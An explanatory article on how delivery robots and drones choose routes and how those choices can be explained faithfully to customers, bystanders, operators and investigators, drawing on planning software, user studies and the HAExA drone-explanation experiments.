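# How Delivery Drones and Delivery Robots Can Explain Their Path Decisions

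## How delivery robots choose a path, and what it means to explain one

A delivery robot is a drone or ground vehicle that carries goods and chooses its own movements for most of the trip. Ground robots are usually wheeled boxes that keep to the pavement. According to CampusDish's *How do robots know where they’re going?*, a page for customers at the University of New Mexico, one common model weighs 45 pounds (about 20 kg), carries around 20 pounds and travels at 4 mph. Drones are small aircraft that fly to the customer's address and lower or drop the parcel there.

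A delivery robot chooses a street, waits at a kerb, swerves round a pushchair or turns back on its own. A recipient whose order took a longer route may want to know why, as may a bystander who had to step aside, the operator who supervises the fleet, or an investigator after an accident. Research on explainable robot navigation aims to give them an answer. Halilovic (2025), in *Explainable Robot Navigation*, treats the field as part of explainable AI, the wider effort to make complex algorithms transparent.

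By late 2026, delivery robots are in daily commercial use, but only in some places. Starship Technologies (2026), whose six-wheeled robots carry groceries and hot food, reported in June that it had made more than 10 million deliveries and had over 3,000 robots at more than 300 locations in eight countries. It was also withdrawing from American university campuses. *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor* (Stenlund, 2026), citing *The Economist*, says the fleet grew from 127 robots in 2018 to 2,414 at the end of 2025. Serve Robotics, an American rival, told investors in November that its robots complete 99.9% of their deliveries and that it was launching in Gold Coast, Australia, according to NewsBreak's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

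The drone operator Zipline (2026) announced in July that it had passed 2.5 million commercial deliveries, one million of them in the previous year, with roughly 70% of its flights in the United States. The following month, Zipline (2026) published a plan with Uber for one million deliveries a day, about 365 times its daily average for that year. Uber Eats began its Zipline flights only in mid-November, in Spring, Texas (Park, 2026). Nearly all of these numbers come from companies that sell the services they describe.

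### From the order to the door

Suppose a customer orders lunch from a shop a few streets away, and a pavement robot can reach her by two routes, each with one road crossing. Mill Street is 400 metres long, and 100 of those metres are crowded. Park Path is 520 metres long and has no crowd. The streets are invented, but the robot chooses between them using ordinary path-planning methods.

A delivery robot's path choice starts with a map made before any order is placed. Starship Technologies surveys the pavements around a shop before it opens a service there, and claims that it can map a whole city in a month. Ordinary street maps are not enough for the robots. Ahti Heinla, the company's co-founder, told Digital Trends' *Inside the mind of an autonomous delivery robot* (2020) that such maps suit people, who already know which part of a road to walk on. Starship therefore begins with satellite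 images and uses machine-learning tools to divide the ground into connected lines of different types, such as pavements, road crossings and driveways. The robot behaves differently on each type.

The route planner is the program that picks the whole way from start to destination, usually by finding the path of lowest cost. Cost here has nothing to do with money. It is a number that the planner tries to keep low, a weighted sum of such things as distance, crowding and risk. For the lunch delivery the formula is:

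cost = metres + 2 × crowded metres + 60 × crossings

| | Mill Street | Park Path |
|---|---|---|
| Length (1 per metre) | 400 | 520 |
| Crowding (2 per crowded metre) | 200 | 0 |
| Road crossings (60 each) | 60 | 60 |
| Total cost | 660 | 580 |

Park Path's weighted total is 80 lower, so the robot takes it. Each crowded metre counts as three clear metres, one for its length and two for the crowd, and each crossing counts as 60 clear metres. Engineers set these weights. The planner stores the figure 60 but not the reason for choosing it, so that explanation has to come from the company.

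Real route planners work much like this. Nav2, an open-source navigation package for robots, stores the map as a graph, with nodes for places and edges for the stretches between them. Several small programs each give every edge a score. One scores distance, another reads a fixed penalty from the map file, another scores the type of path, and another accepts live values from outside, such as a second robot's report that a stretch is blocked. Some of these programs have a weight, which an engineer can set to decide how much the score matters. Nav2 then runs Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outwards from the start and always extends the partial route with the lowest total score, so when it settles on the destination, no route with a lower total can remain. An engineer could assemble the Mill Street formula from these parts. Starship's planner seems to follow the same principle. Digital Trends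 reports that it assigns a penalty to every situation the robot will meet on the way, and accepts a longer route if that route is quicker and safer.

The robot's cameras cannot see round the corner into Mill Street, so the crowding figure must come from another source, such as records of earlier trips or a robot that has just been there. Information from either could be out of date by the time the lunch leaves the shop. "Mill Street was crowded" therefore means only that the planner used a figure of 100 crowded metres when it compared the routes.

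Once the robot sets off, it relies heavily on its sensors. Starship Technologies' *Videos about Starship Robots* lists twelve cameras, ultrasonic sensors and radar. The robot works out where it is by comparing what its cameras pick up with landmarks that earlier robots recorded, mostly edges and other abstract shapes. Working out what is around it is harder. *How neural networks help delivery robots navigate* (Pärnamaa, 2018) explains that a sensor may detect an object ten metres away without identifying it. A neural network therefore processes images and returns a list of boxes with a category for each, such as car or pedestrian. Pärnamaa, an engineer at Starship, says dozens of other components rely on that list. The robot's hardware is cheap by design. Kristjan Korjus of Starship told a London audience in 2018 that the company's price target meant "every sensor is quite crappy", according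 to MIT Technology Review's *Why sidewalk delivery robots still need safety drivers* (2018).

The route planner produces a line on a map, which isn't enough to get the robot past two people who have stopped to talk on Park Path. A program called the local planner handles this by choosing the next second or so of movement around what the sensors detect. *Motion and Path Planning for a Differential Drive Robot* (Loomets, 2023), a master's thesis written with Starship, describes one design. The program builds a tree of short possible movements from the robot's current position, uses a mathematical model of the robot to predict where each would lead, scores the results for speed, safety and smoothness, and picks the branch with the best score. The robot has little room to move, since 94% of pavements in Starship's map of Tallinn are between one and three metres wide. It can turn on the spot but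 cannot slide sideways, and reversing is riskier than driving forwards because most of the sensors face ahead.

The route planner has no access to these reasons, and the two programs often work from different maps of the same street. Foxglove's *Autonomous Robot Navigation and Nav2* describes the usual arrangement, in which the route planner reads a large cost map that updates slowly, while the program steering the robot reads a small one, built from sensor data, that updates quickly. A dog that wanders across the path may appear in the small map and be gone before the large one updates, so the large map would not show why the robot swerved.

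According to Starship Technologies' *Robots ‘in the wild’* (2022), the robot slows down and steers round pedestrians or stops, depending on how far away they are, and on a narrow pavement it reverses out of the way. Stopping for an obstacle is safe on a pavement, but on a driveway or in the middle of a crossing it blocks vehicles, so the robot has to do something else. Its response to the same obstacle can therefore differ with the type of line it is on.

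Now suppose a fallen branch blocks Park Path halfway along. In Nav2, an optional monitor checks the route for obstacles, by default up to five metres ahead. If it detects a blockage, it marks that edge as closed and the planner searches again, which takes 44 milliseconds on average even with a million nodes in the graph. The new search starts from the robot's current position, so the robot may turn back and take Mill Street, the route it rejected ten minutes earlier at a cost of 660. A perception fault can also fill the map with false obstacles. Nav2's *Navigation Servers* describes a recovery behaviour that clears the map so that the robot can try again.

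When the software cannot handle a situation, a person can step in. Pärnamaa gives the example of electric scooters, which appeared suddenly on pavements. A network trained before then has trouble classifying them, its results disagree with those of other sensors, and the robot requests help from a human operator. CampusDish gives the aim as 99% autonomous operation, without specifying whether that means time, distance or trips, and adds that a person can take control at any moment. Stenlund reports a fall of about 87% in human interventions per kilometre, and notes that the robots can work without a connection to a data centre. The remaining interventions still complicate explanations. If an operator turned the robot round, the correct answer to "why did it turn back?" is the operator's reason, and an answer based on the planner's path costs at the time would be wrong.

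Satellite positioning brings a robot to the right address, but the robot still has to find the entrance, which may be beside the garage or at the end of a garden path. Smithsonian Magazine's *Helping Delivery Robots Find Your Front Door* describes a system that MIT researchers trained to recognise features such as driveways and mailboxes and to learn which of them tend to lead to a door. From what the robot sees, the system maps the estimated "cost-to-go", roughly how much of the journey remains from each spot, and the robot heads where that estimate is low. The robot is still minimising a cost, but it uses values that a network has learned to estimate.

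### What changes for a drone

A drone goes through a similar sequence but must account for more. In *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a complete pipeline for uncrewed aircraft, most of it aimed at aircraft larger than food-delivery drones. A pilot types the mission in ordinary language, and a large language model turns it into candidate places and limits. A route planner chooses which places to visit and in what order. A path planner then sets waypoints between them that avoid controlled airspace and bad weather, and a control platform adds the manoeuvres for take-off and landing. A safety pilot watches the flight and can override it.

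The language model in this system interprets the request, and conventional algorithms plan the path. So if the pilot asks the model why the aircraft went west, its answer will only be a guess unless someone gives it the path planner's data.

For a drone, altitude adds a third dimension to the search, and climbing uses energy. A metre into a headwind drains the battery faster than a metre with the wind behind, so the best way out may not be the best way home. The drone must also keep enough charge to return, however good a longer route is otherwise. A no-fly zone differs from all the terms in the Mill Street formula because no saving in distance can outweigh it. The planner removes every path through the zone before it compares the rest. Nav2's scoring programs can do the same for ground robots by declaring an edge invalid instead of giving it a high penalty. If a drone was not allowed to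 fly over a school, a listener who is told that "flying over the school would have scored worse" will wrongly suppose that a strong enough headwind could have changed the outcome. The drone also needs somewhere to leave the parcel, and a washing line or a child in the garden can rule out a spot that looked fine on the map.

### Where the reasons are

The lunch robot's planner is written by hand. People named its terms, chose its weights and can read off the value of each term for each route, so the reasons for a choice are already available as numbers. Explaining the choice mostly means selecting which reasons to give and putting them into words.

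Other robots run on a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. This rule is often a trained neural network. Halilovic cites work by He, Aouf and Song on drones that plan their paths with deep reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and reward. Vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and output movements, are a newer design of the same general kind. A network of this kind may well avoid crowds reliably, but it has no entry that sets a weight for crowding. Instead, training adjusts a great many numerical weights until the robot behaves as intended. Anyone who wants to explain the robot's choices has to reconstruct the reasons from outside, by experimenting or by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour, and can get them wrong.

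Many working robots mix the two. TBPN Digest's *Starship's Ahti Heinla* (2025), a second-hand summary of an interview, reports that Starship combines conventional code, neural networks and remote human help. It says the company avoids using a single network from camera to wheels because it would be hard to prove such a network safe over 100,000 road crossings a day. The summary is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with Pärnamaa's description of a detection network whose output feeds dozens of other components.

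In a mixed system, people can read the planner's reasons, but its inputs come from a network that can be wrong. Pärnamaa lists mistakes such as detecting people on posters and cars in window reflections, and the network can also report an object where there is only empty space. If a robot brakes for a poster and reports "I stopped because a person was ahead," it has given the actual reason for its decision, even though no person was there. From that report, an operator can learn that the planner worked and the detector failed, which is what she needs to know, as long as nobody takes the report as a description of the street.

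### Explanations, foils and faithfulness

To explain a path decision is to state what led the robot to choose that path, in a form the listener can use. A complete list of causes would include every edge on the map and every weight in the formula, and hardly anyone who asks "why?" wants that. When the customer asks why her lunch came through the park, she wants to know why the robot took Park Path rather than Mill Street, which is shorter.

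A question of that form calls for a contrastive explanation, which names the difference that decided the choice. The alternative she had in mind, Mill Street, is called the foil. A good answer here would be "Mill Street had 100 crowded metres, and avoiding them was worth the extra 120 metres through the park." The answer leaves out the road crossings because the planner counted 60 for them on both routes, so they did not affect the result. The answer changes with the foil. If a neighbour asks why the robot did not cut across the lawn, the explanation should be that the map has no route there, and the crowd on Mill Street is irrelevant. Halilovic names the comparison of paths as one of the main strands of research so far, and gives a 2021 paper by Krarup and colleagues on contrastive explanations of plans as the example.

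Suppose the delivery app instead shows the customer the message "I took Park Path because it is better lit." The park may really have better lamps, and the reason sounds sensible, perhaps more so than one about crowded metres. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if its stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision. The explanation about lighting is not faithful, because the planner has no term for lighting. Even if every lamp in the park had been broken, the planner's total for Park Path would still have been 580. An explanation can also be faithful but not plausible, such as "580 is less than 660", which would mean nothing to most customers.

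The sentence about the lamps could go unchallenged for a long time, since every word in it may be true and the customer cannot inspect the planner. Catching it takes a deliberate test of faithfulness or a change in conditions on the street. If she orders again at ten that night, that explanation would lead her to expect the robot to come through the park. But the crowd has gone home, so Mill Street now has a path cost of 460, compared with 580 for Park Path, and the robot takes Mill Street even though it is dark.

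## What an explanation should contain, and when to give it

Designers have to work out who is asking, and what they want to know, before wording an explanation. The customer whose lunch came through the park wanted to know why the robot had not used Mill Street. A man on a bench in the park would have asked other things, such as what the robot was for and whether it was about to stop beside him. Explaining the choice of route would not help him.

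Most questions about a delivery robot's movements take one of five forms.

| Question | What the answer needs | Answer for the lunch robot |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | The current action | Carrying a food order along Park Path |
| Why this way? | The deciding reason | The planner's figures showed no crowd here |
| Why not that way? | The foil, and what counted against it | Mill Street had 100 crowded metres |
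| What next? | The next step | Crossing the road, then stopping at the gate |
| What should I do? | An instruction, or word that none is needed | Meet the robot at the gate |

People who ask "Why this way?" usually also want to know "Why not that way?" *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, 2021) points out that people look for an explanation in the difference between what happened and what they had expected. It also cites Lim and Dey, who found that people in studies of context-aware applications (programs that adapt to their surroundings) often asked "Why not ...?" An answer should therefore name a foil, the alternative the person probably expected, even when the person has not mentioned one. For a customer with a map on her phone, a good guess is the shortest route.

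Any of these answers may also need a statement of confidence. The lunch robot's planner calculated no probability of being right, so a figure such as "90% sure" would be made up. If the engineers have stored the source and age of the planner's crowding figure, the message can include "according to a report from 12:10", which gives the customer a fair idea of how far to rely on it.

Statements about the robot's next step need similar care. The route planner plans the whole path to the gate, but the local planner plans only a second or so ahead. If a pedestrian steps sideways, "I will pass on your left" can be false before she has finished reading it.

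### One route, four explanations

Suppose that the crowding figure came from another robot, which drove along Mill Street at 12:10, and that the lunch left the shop at 12:22. The customer could receive this message in her app:

"Your lunch is coming through the park instead of along Mill Street, where a robot reported about 100 metres of crowding at 12:10. This adds about a minute. Please meet the robot at your gate."

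The extra 120 metres take a little over a minute at 4 mph, and she can understand a minute's delay more easily than 80 points of path cost. She also learns how old the report is, so the message still makes sense if her neighbour has just walked down an empty Mill Street.

For the two people chatting on Park Path, a small screen on the robot could read:

"Food delivery. Waiting for room to pass."

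They didn't expect the robot on Mill Street, so the comparison would only delay the part that concerns them. The message also doesn't guarantee which side the robot will take.

An operator with a dozen robots on her screen mainly wants to know whether this one needs her:

"Robot 14 is on Park Path instead of Mill Street because the path cost is lower, 580 against 660. At 12:10, 100 m of Mill Street was reported as crowded. The planner would have chosen Mill Street if less than 60 m had been crowded. No action is needed."

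She can tell from the 60-metre figure how wrong the report would have to be to change the robot's choice. If her own camera view shows an almost empty street, she knows the robot's detour is unnecessary.

An investigator needs the whole comparison:

"At 12:22 the route planner compared two routes and chose Park Path because it had the lower score. The planner adds 1 point per metre, 2 more per crowded metre and 60 per crossing. Park Path is 520 metres long, with no crowded metres and one crossing, so it scored 580. Mill Street is 400 metres long, with 100 crowded metres and one crossing, so it scored 660. The crowding figure came from robot 9 at 12:10. No operator changed the route."

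The investigator's message includes the road crossings, which the customer's message could leave out, because after a collision at a crossing the investigator may well want to know whether a penalty of 60 was too low. The company can provide this message only if it has kept the figures, which is a matter for accident records.

All four messages are faithful, although each selects different facts.

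### What recipients and bystanders want to know

The wording of those messages is based on guesses about what each person needs. For drones, researchers have asked people directly. Lingam, Verstegen and colleagues (2025), in *Human interactions with delivery drones in public spaces*, interviewed twelve people in the Netherlands for about an hour each, then brought them back in four groups of three to sketch drones and draw storyboards. The participants imagined a drone delivering a parcel in a park, both as the customer and as a passer-by. In the interviews, they sorted their wishes into things the drone must, should, could or won't have.

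For the recipient's role, the largest group of wishes (22) concerned recognition, which covers finding the right drone and proving that the parcel is yours, followed by tracking (17). For the bystander's role, recognition was again the largest group (15), but here it meant learning what the drone was for and who was expecting it. Six bystander wishes concerned landing and take-off, and none concerned tracking.

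Their worries also changed as the delivery went on:

| Stage | Recipient | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Order and flight | How will this work? When will it come, and where is it now? | (not yet involved) |
| Arrival | Which drone is mine? | What is it doing here? |
| Delivery | Will it land or lower the parcel? Where, and how close can I go? | Which patch of ground should I avoid? |
| Departure | Will it leave before I have my parcel? | Is it safe to walk there yet? |

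The table contains almost no "why" questions. People wanted to know what the drone was doing, what it would do next and what they should do. This is partly because Lingam, Verstegen and colleagues asked what would make an encounter feel more certain and did not stage a strange detour. The result is still a useful correction to research that concentrates on reasons. A bystander who cannot tell whether a drone is about to land on the grass in front of her has little use for the reasons behind its route. The recipient is more likely to ask for reasons, because two of the four groups wanted her to see the flight route on her phone, where she could notice a detour.

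All twelve participants wanted recipients to get their information by phone, but only one mentioned phones for bystanders. Most were uncomfortable with expecting a passer-by to open an app to find out about a drone. A company can therefore send its customer several sentences and a map, but has to reach bystanders through what they can see or hear on the street.

Anything the robot shows on the street is also public. Recipients did not want a drone to announce their names and preferred a code, such as a number on the drone that matches one on their phone. Yet in a later experiment with bystanders, one participant wanted to know "who it came for". A message such as "A delivery for someone in this park" would answer part of that question without identifying anyone. Bystanders also worried about whether the drone was filming them, and some participants suggested a light to indicate recording.

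Participants who found a talking drone intrusive when it carried snacks accepted sirens and spoken announcements when it carried a medical parcel in an emergency. Most also expected that a bystander might have to take the parcel and help the patient. The bystander would then need the recipient's instructions but wouldn't have the recipient's app, so a message system that fixes each person's role when the order is placed would not give them those instructions.

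Recipients were willing to do only small things, such as scan a code or tell the drone to move a little to the left, and bystanders did not want to be involved unless safety was at stake. *Thumbs up or pointing?* (Lingam, Woziwodski and colleagues, 2025) tested recipient involvement in augmented reality, with a drone that could not identify a safe place for the parcel and asked the recipient to guide it by hand gestures. Participants preferred a basic level of involvement and trusted the drone more at that level. So when a robot needs something from a person, the request should be small.

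Twelve participants can show what kinds of question arise, but not how common each kind is. They were all between 25 and 34, had training in design and liked technology. None had ever seen a delivery drone, partly because Dutch rules keep drones heavier than 500 grams at least 50 metres from people, so the encounters they described were imagined.

### Where a signal works better than a sentence

Two larger experiments then tested ways of answering "what next?" without words. In *Delivery from the sky* (Lingam, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2026), 150 people in the United States watched videos as recipients. In *Unpacking the message* (Lingam, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2026), 150 people watched the same kind of videos while imagining themselves as bystanders. In each 35-second clip, a simulated drone came down to seven metres above a park, delivered a parcel and left. It landed in half the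 clips and lowered the parcel on a cable in the other half.

The drone had one of three visual signals, or none. The first was a screen with moving arrows, like the indicator in a lift. The second was a pair of lights, one above the other. The lower light blinked as the parcel went down, and the upper one blinked as the drone left. The third projected a large H inside a ring onto the ground, like a helicopter pad. The H blinked during the delivery and the ring blinked during take-off. The researchers did not tell participants what the signals meant, because a real passer-by would not have been told either.

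In both experiments, people felt most uncertain when the drone gave no signal. Bystanders' uncertainty averaged 5.11 on a scale from 1 to 7 when it landed without one. The lights were the least helpful signal because viewers had trouble telling the upper light from the lower one while the drone hovered overhead. Recipients rated the arrows and the projection about equally for clarity and trust, but both recipients and bystanders ranked the projection as their favorite.

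The signal mattered far more than whether the drone delivered by landing or by cable. For recipients' uncertainty, partial eta squared (the share of variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside) was 0.43 for the signal and 0.003 for the delivery method.

A ring projected on the grass marks the spot where a parcel will land. Everyone nearby can see it at once, whatever language they speak, and they don't have to look up. A written message such as "The parcel will come down two metres to the left of the bench" takes longer to read, and the reader then has to find the bench. Projections may also work well for pavement robots. Lingam and colleagues cite an experiment by Hetherington and colleagues in which arrows projected by a ground robot made its movements easier to understand than lights did.

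Signals can also be ambiguous, however. Some viewers thought the H meant that the drone would land, even when it was going to use the cable, and suggested an X or the words "delivering package" instead. One bystander noticed that a downward arrow could refer to the drone or to the parcel. Several recipients asked for a red ring while the area was unsafe, but in traffic a red light can describe what a vehicle is doing or tell other people what to do, and these call for different reactions.

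The more serious problem was that signals made people willing to approach the drop-off spot earlier. Most recipients intended to wait until the drone had left if it gave no signal, but with a signal more of them were ready to approach before take-off, and some before the parcel had come down. Bystanders also became willing to cross the spot earlier, and the share who would cross before the drop-off was largest with the projection. Lingam and colleagues warn that people who approach early could get in the drone's way.

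The signals showed what the drone would do next, but people had to work out for themselves what to do. Participants complained that none of the three signals showed when it was safe to approach, and one bystander asked for an "all clear". Lingam and colleagues recommend that the projection show bystanders whether to cross. Higher ratings for certainty and trust are therefore not enough for a designer, because a signal could receive both and still lead a child to walk under a descending parcel sooner.

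The experimenters left out sound because propellers would drown it out and because people dislike drone noise. But someone looking at her phone won't notice a ring on the grass, and many bystanders wrote that the drone had to catch their attention first. In the earlier interviews, one participant proposed using lights at a distance and sound close by. That seems sensible for a drone and perhaps more so for a pavement robot, whose quieter motor would let people hear a short tone. Sunlight is another open problem. The videos showed a calm, bright day from a fixed viewpoint, with no glare on the screen and nobody standing on the H.

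None of these signals could have explained the choice of Park Path. An arrow can show the direction of travel, but it can't show that a crowd was the reason for avoiding Mill Street. That explanation requires words, and the person receiving it needs time to read them.

### HAExA and the decision to send a message

An operator's job includes reading the drones' messages on a screen, but if ten drones each report every turn, she will soon have more messages than she has time to read. Mualla and colleagues built the Human-Agent Explainability Architecture (HAExA) for this situation. In their scenario, several drones deliver parcels in a city while one person oversees them but does not control them.

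HAExA represents each drone by a software agent that has beliefs, desires and intentions in a technical sense. A belief is a stored entry about the surroundings, such as "Package 1 is waiting at the corner", and it may be out of date. A desire is an outcome the agent could pursue, and an intention is one it has committed to.

To decide whether an explanation is due, the agent compares its current beliefs B with its previous beliefs B_old:

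change in beliefs = (B without B_old) together with (B_old without B)

The first part holds new beliefs, and the second holds those that have disappeared. The agent removes duplicates, counts the remaining beliefs, and compares the count with a threshold. It does the same for intentions, with a separate threshold, and produces an explanation if either count exceeds its threshold.

In a normal situation the message is a plain statement, sometimes with a reason, such as "UAV 1 is delivering Package 1 to Storehouse S" (a UAV, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is a drone). Suppose UAV 1 is flying towards Package 1 when another drone delivers it, so UAV 1 drops its plan and turns towards Package 2. The message "UAV 1 is moving towards Package 2" would be true, but it would confuse an operator who had just read that UAV 1 was collecting Package 1. Because both the beliefs and the intentions have changed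 substantially, HAExA treats the situation as abnormal and generates a contrastive explanation: UAV 1 is moving towards Package 2 instead of Package 1 because another drone has delivered Package 1.

To build such a sentence, the agent has to remember the plan it gave up. The foil comes from the old plan, the action from the new plan, and the reason from the changed belief or intention. Mualla and colleagues also allow a shorter form that leaves out "instead of Package 1" when the operator can work it out.

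The messages then go to an assistant agent, which receives the reports of all the drones. It first updates them, and in doing so it can detect conflicts between reports, add a fact that one drone lacked, or turn a plain statement into a contrast. Then it filters them. The drones assign each message a priority, and a static filter gives the operator only the messages above a fixed level. An adaptive filter has three thresholds for the number of messages waiting. Depending on which one the count has passed, it shortens contrasts to plain statements, reduces the number of messages, or does both.

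The trigger counts changes in belief without weighing their importance, so "a child is standing under the parcel" counts the same as "the battery is at 61%". A working system would need to give some beliefs more weight, or let certain ones trigger a message regardless of the count.

The lunch delivery exposes a different gap, which is that a trigger based on changes in the robot can miss a customer's surprise. When a fallen branch turns the robot back towards Mill Street, its beliefs and plan both change, so a trigger like HAExA's can fire, and the abandoned plan provides the foil. But Park Path was the robot's plan from the start, and it surprises only the customer, who expected Mill Street. HAExA would miss this because it detects surprises by comparing the drone with its own past. The system could catch this case if it also stored a guess at the route the customer expects, such as the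 shortest one on the map, and sent a contrastive explanation whenever the planned route differed from it.

### What the HAExA experiments found

The first test, reported in *Human-agent Explainability*, a 2020 conference paper by Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, was small. It showed 27 students a simulation of parcel drones. Eleven saw no explanations, eight saw detailed ones and eight saw explanations with a static filter. On a scale of 1 to 5, students who received either kind of explanation gave their understanding a median rating of 4, against 3 for those who received none (p = 0.018). With only eight students in each group, detailed and filtered explanations were harder to compare. The two groups differed on whether one viewing had been enough to understand the simulation, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058).

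For the 2021 study, Mualla and colleagues recruited 90 volunteers online, with an average age of 26, and randomly assigned 30 to each of three versions. One group read plain statements with a static filter, another read plain statements with the adaptive filter, and the third had the adaptive filter with contrasts for abnormal situations. Everyone watched the same five sequences. The last was meant to overload them, with ten drones, 27 packages and nine abnormal situations in 95 seconds.

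Participants then rated statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), or on similar five-point scales. They also estimated how many packages the drones had delivered and how many problems had occurred. The table gives the average for each group.

| | Static filter, plain | Adaptive filter, plain | Adaptive filter, contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten drones were not too much to follow | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.63 |
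| One viewing was enough | 2.87 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| The simulation helped me understand how it works | 3.13 | 3.87 | 4.33 |
| My understanding | 3.23 | 3.77 | 4.23 |
| The explanation improved my understanding | 2.83 | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| The last sequence had enough detail | 2.57 | 3.53 | 3.57 |
| Packages delivered (correct answer: 30) | 14.97 | 20.13 | 24.07 |
| Problems (correct answer: 12) | 3.27 | 6.10 | 7.87 |

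The study's main positive result is that the version with contrasts scored significantly higher than the static version on all six ratings. However, that version also used the adaptive filter, so the contrasts can't explain the whole gain. More than half of the gain on every rating appeared when only the filter changed, and adding contrasts to the adaptive filter made no significant difference on any rating. Average ratings still tended to be higher with contrasts, and groups of 30 could easily miss a moderate benefit, so the experiment doesn't settle whether contrasts add anything beyond the filter.

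The adaptive filter may have hidden some of the benefit. When messages accumulate, two of its three settings turn contrasts back into plain statements. The two groups with the adaptive filter could therefore have read much the same text in the crowded last sequence, which would fit their almost identical scores for whether it had enough detail.

Mualla and colleagues conclude that designers can use contrasts in all cases without fear of overwhelming people. Finding no difference cannot establish that, although the data contain no sign of harm either. The operators' basic problem remained, since even the best group gave an average rating of 2.63, below the neutral point, to the statement that ten drones were not too much to follow.

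The two estimates are useful because they do not depend on people's opinion of their own understanding. All the groups guessed too low, and the group with contrasts came closest. But counting packages mostly tests attention. A participant could lose count at 20 and still know why UAV 1 had turned away from Package 1. Nobody asked participants about that choice, and their ratings concerned "the simulation tool" as a whole. To find out whether a contrast explains a choice, an experimenter would have to ask participants about the choice or have them predict the next one.

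Trust did not improve. No pair of groups differed significantly on any of the five questions, which covered confidence, predictability, reliability, efficiency and wariness. The largest difference was unfavorable to the contrast group, which rated the simulation less predictable than the group that read plain statements passed through the same filter (p = 0.057). If that difference is real, the contrast group's messages may have caused it by drawing attention to every change of plan. Mualla and colleagues suggest that trust needs time to build and that researchers should measure it repeatedly.

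Lingam and colleagues did find higher trust in their video experiments, but their question was narrower. Participants rated whether they trusted the lights, arrows or projection to inform them of the drone's actions. A person can trust an arrow to point the right way and still doubt that the drone should fly over a playground.

### Brevity against completeness

Mualla and colleagues define a parsimonious explanation as the simplest one that still describes the situation adequately, but this doesn't specify how much detail is adequate. They discuss a study by Kulesza and colleagues that used a recommendation program to look for the best balance between a short explanation and a complete one. The study, which had 17 participants, found no such balance, and its results favoured complete explanations. Mualla and colleagues reply that the sample was small and that the task didn't put participants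 under pressure.

The two findings are compatible if the limit is the reader's attention. A customer with one robot and a minute to spare can read a full account of Park Path, but the operator can't read ten of them in that time. Length should therefore depend on how many messages a person receives at once and how soon she has to act. HAExA's adaptive filter approximates this by counting messages, but it would work better if it also measured urgency.

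A short message is also less of a problem if the reader can open the rest with one tap. The customer's app could show "Coming through the park to avoid a crowd reported on Mill Street at 12:10" and open the figures on request. The bystander cannot request more, so her message must be complete. The investigator should get everything from the start because she cannot know in advance which detail will matter.

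A message must keep the reason that decided the route. If the app left out the crowd and showed only "Your lunch is coming through the park", it would describe the route without explaining it. The message must also keep the time of the report, or it will present an old reading as the current state of the street.

Halilovic proposes planning explanations around each person's preferences. This would suit a delivery app, where a regular customer could choose to get a message about every detour or no messages. A blind customer could ask for speech instead of a map, and the app would save that choice.

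Preferences are a less reliable guide for an operator. Mualla and colleagues report that participants in their earlier experiments preferred more detail, but that too much of it eventually overwhelmed them. An operator who sets her screen to show everything on a quiet morning may be unable to keep up at lunchtime, so the system should be able to override her setting when messages build up, and tell her that it has done so. Bystanders' preferences are hard to learn because the robot meets them once, for a few seconds, and would have to identify them. People in the Dutch interviews were worried about that kind of surveillance.

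A customer's preferences also must not change the reason she is given. An app that learned from her ratings could start giving pleasant reasons that the planner didn't use, such as better lighting in the park. She can choose the length and timing of the message, but whether it mentions a crowd must depend on the planner's figures.

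## Explaining a route by comparing it with another

To give a short answer such as "Mill Street had 100 crowded metres", a program has to pick that reason out of everything the route planner added up. If the planner searched for the path with the lowest total score, the program can find the reason by planning the trip again with the customer's alternative as a requirement, then comparing the two scores.

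### Planning the trip again

The customer's question, "Why didn't it take Mill Street?", becomes the constraint that the route must follow Mill Street from end to end. The planner searches again under that constraint, with the same map and weights, and returns the lowest-cost route. The program then subtracts one route's cost from the other's, term by term.

| Term | Park Path minus Mill Street | Place in the answer |
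|---|---|---|
| Length | 520 − 400 = +120 | What the choice costs |
| Crowding | 0 − 200 = −200 | The reason for it |
| Crossings | 60 − 60 = 0 | None |
| Total | 580 − 660 = −80 | Park Path wins by 80 |

The crossings cancel, so the program drops them. Crowding is the only term in favour of Park Path, which makes it the reason. Length counts against Park Path, but it belongs in the answer too, because the extra 120 metres are the price of avoiding the crowd. For any planner that adds up weighted terms, the rule is:

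cost difference = sum over all terms of weight × (amount on the chosen route − amount on the foil)

Negative entries favour the chosen route and positive ones favour the foil.

The program has to use the figures that the planner had at 12:22. Suppose the customer asks at two o'clock, when Mill Street is empty, and the program fetches fresh figures. Mill Street's total is now 460 points, 120 lower than Park Path's, so the program finds no reason for choosing Park Path, although the planner had a good one at 12:22.

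If a customer asks why a drone didn't fly over a school in a no-fly zone, the second search finds no permitted route, so the program can't calculate a difference between the two routes. Instead, it can lift the prohibitions one at a time and search again until it finds a route. This identifies the rule to cite in the answer.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) develops this procedure for plans in general, including those with several robots and many kinds of action. The software adds the person's constraint to the description of the planning problem and gives the result to the original planner. The software then checks that the new plan is also valid for the original problem and displays the two plans side by side with their costs. The planner does not need to be changed, so a company could add explanations to one it already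 trusts.

In one example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, move two pallets between shelves. In the planner's best plan, which takes 20.003 units of time, Jerry carries both pallets, although Tom passes the second one early on. A user might ask why Tom doesn't pick it up. To answer, the software adds a condition to the goal that Tom must have loaded that pallet. The planner then returns a plan that takes 23.502 units, about 3.5 more than when Jerry carries both.

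A constraint can also be too weak. When the user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the planner satisfies the constraint by sending Tom to prepare it, then leaves the rest of the plan much the same. This plan takes 23.004, but preparing the shelf doesn't contribute to any goal. Krarup and colleagues wrote a stricter constraint that requires the action to contribute to a goal, and the resulting plan takes 29.003.

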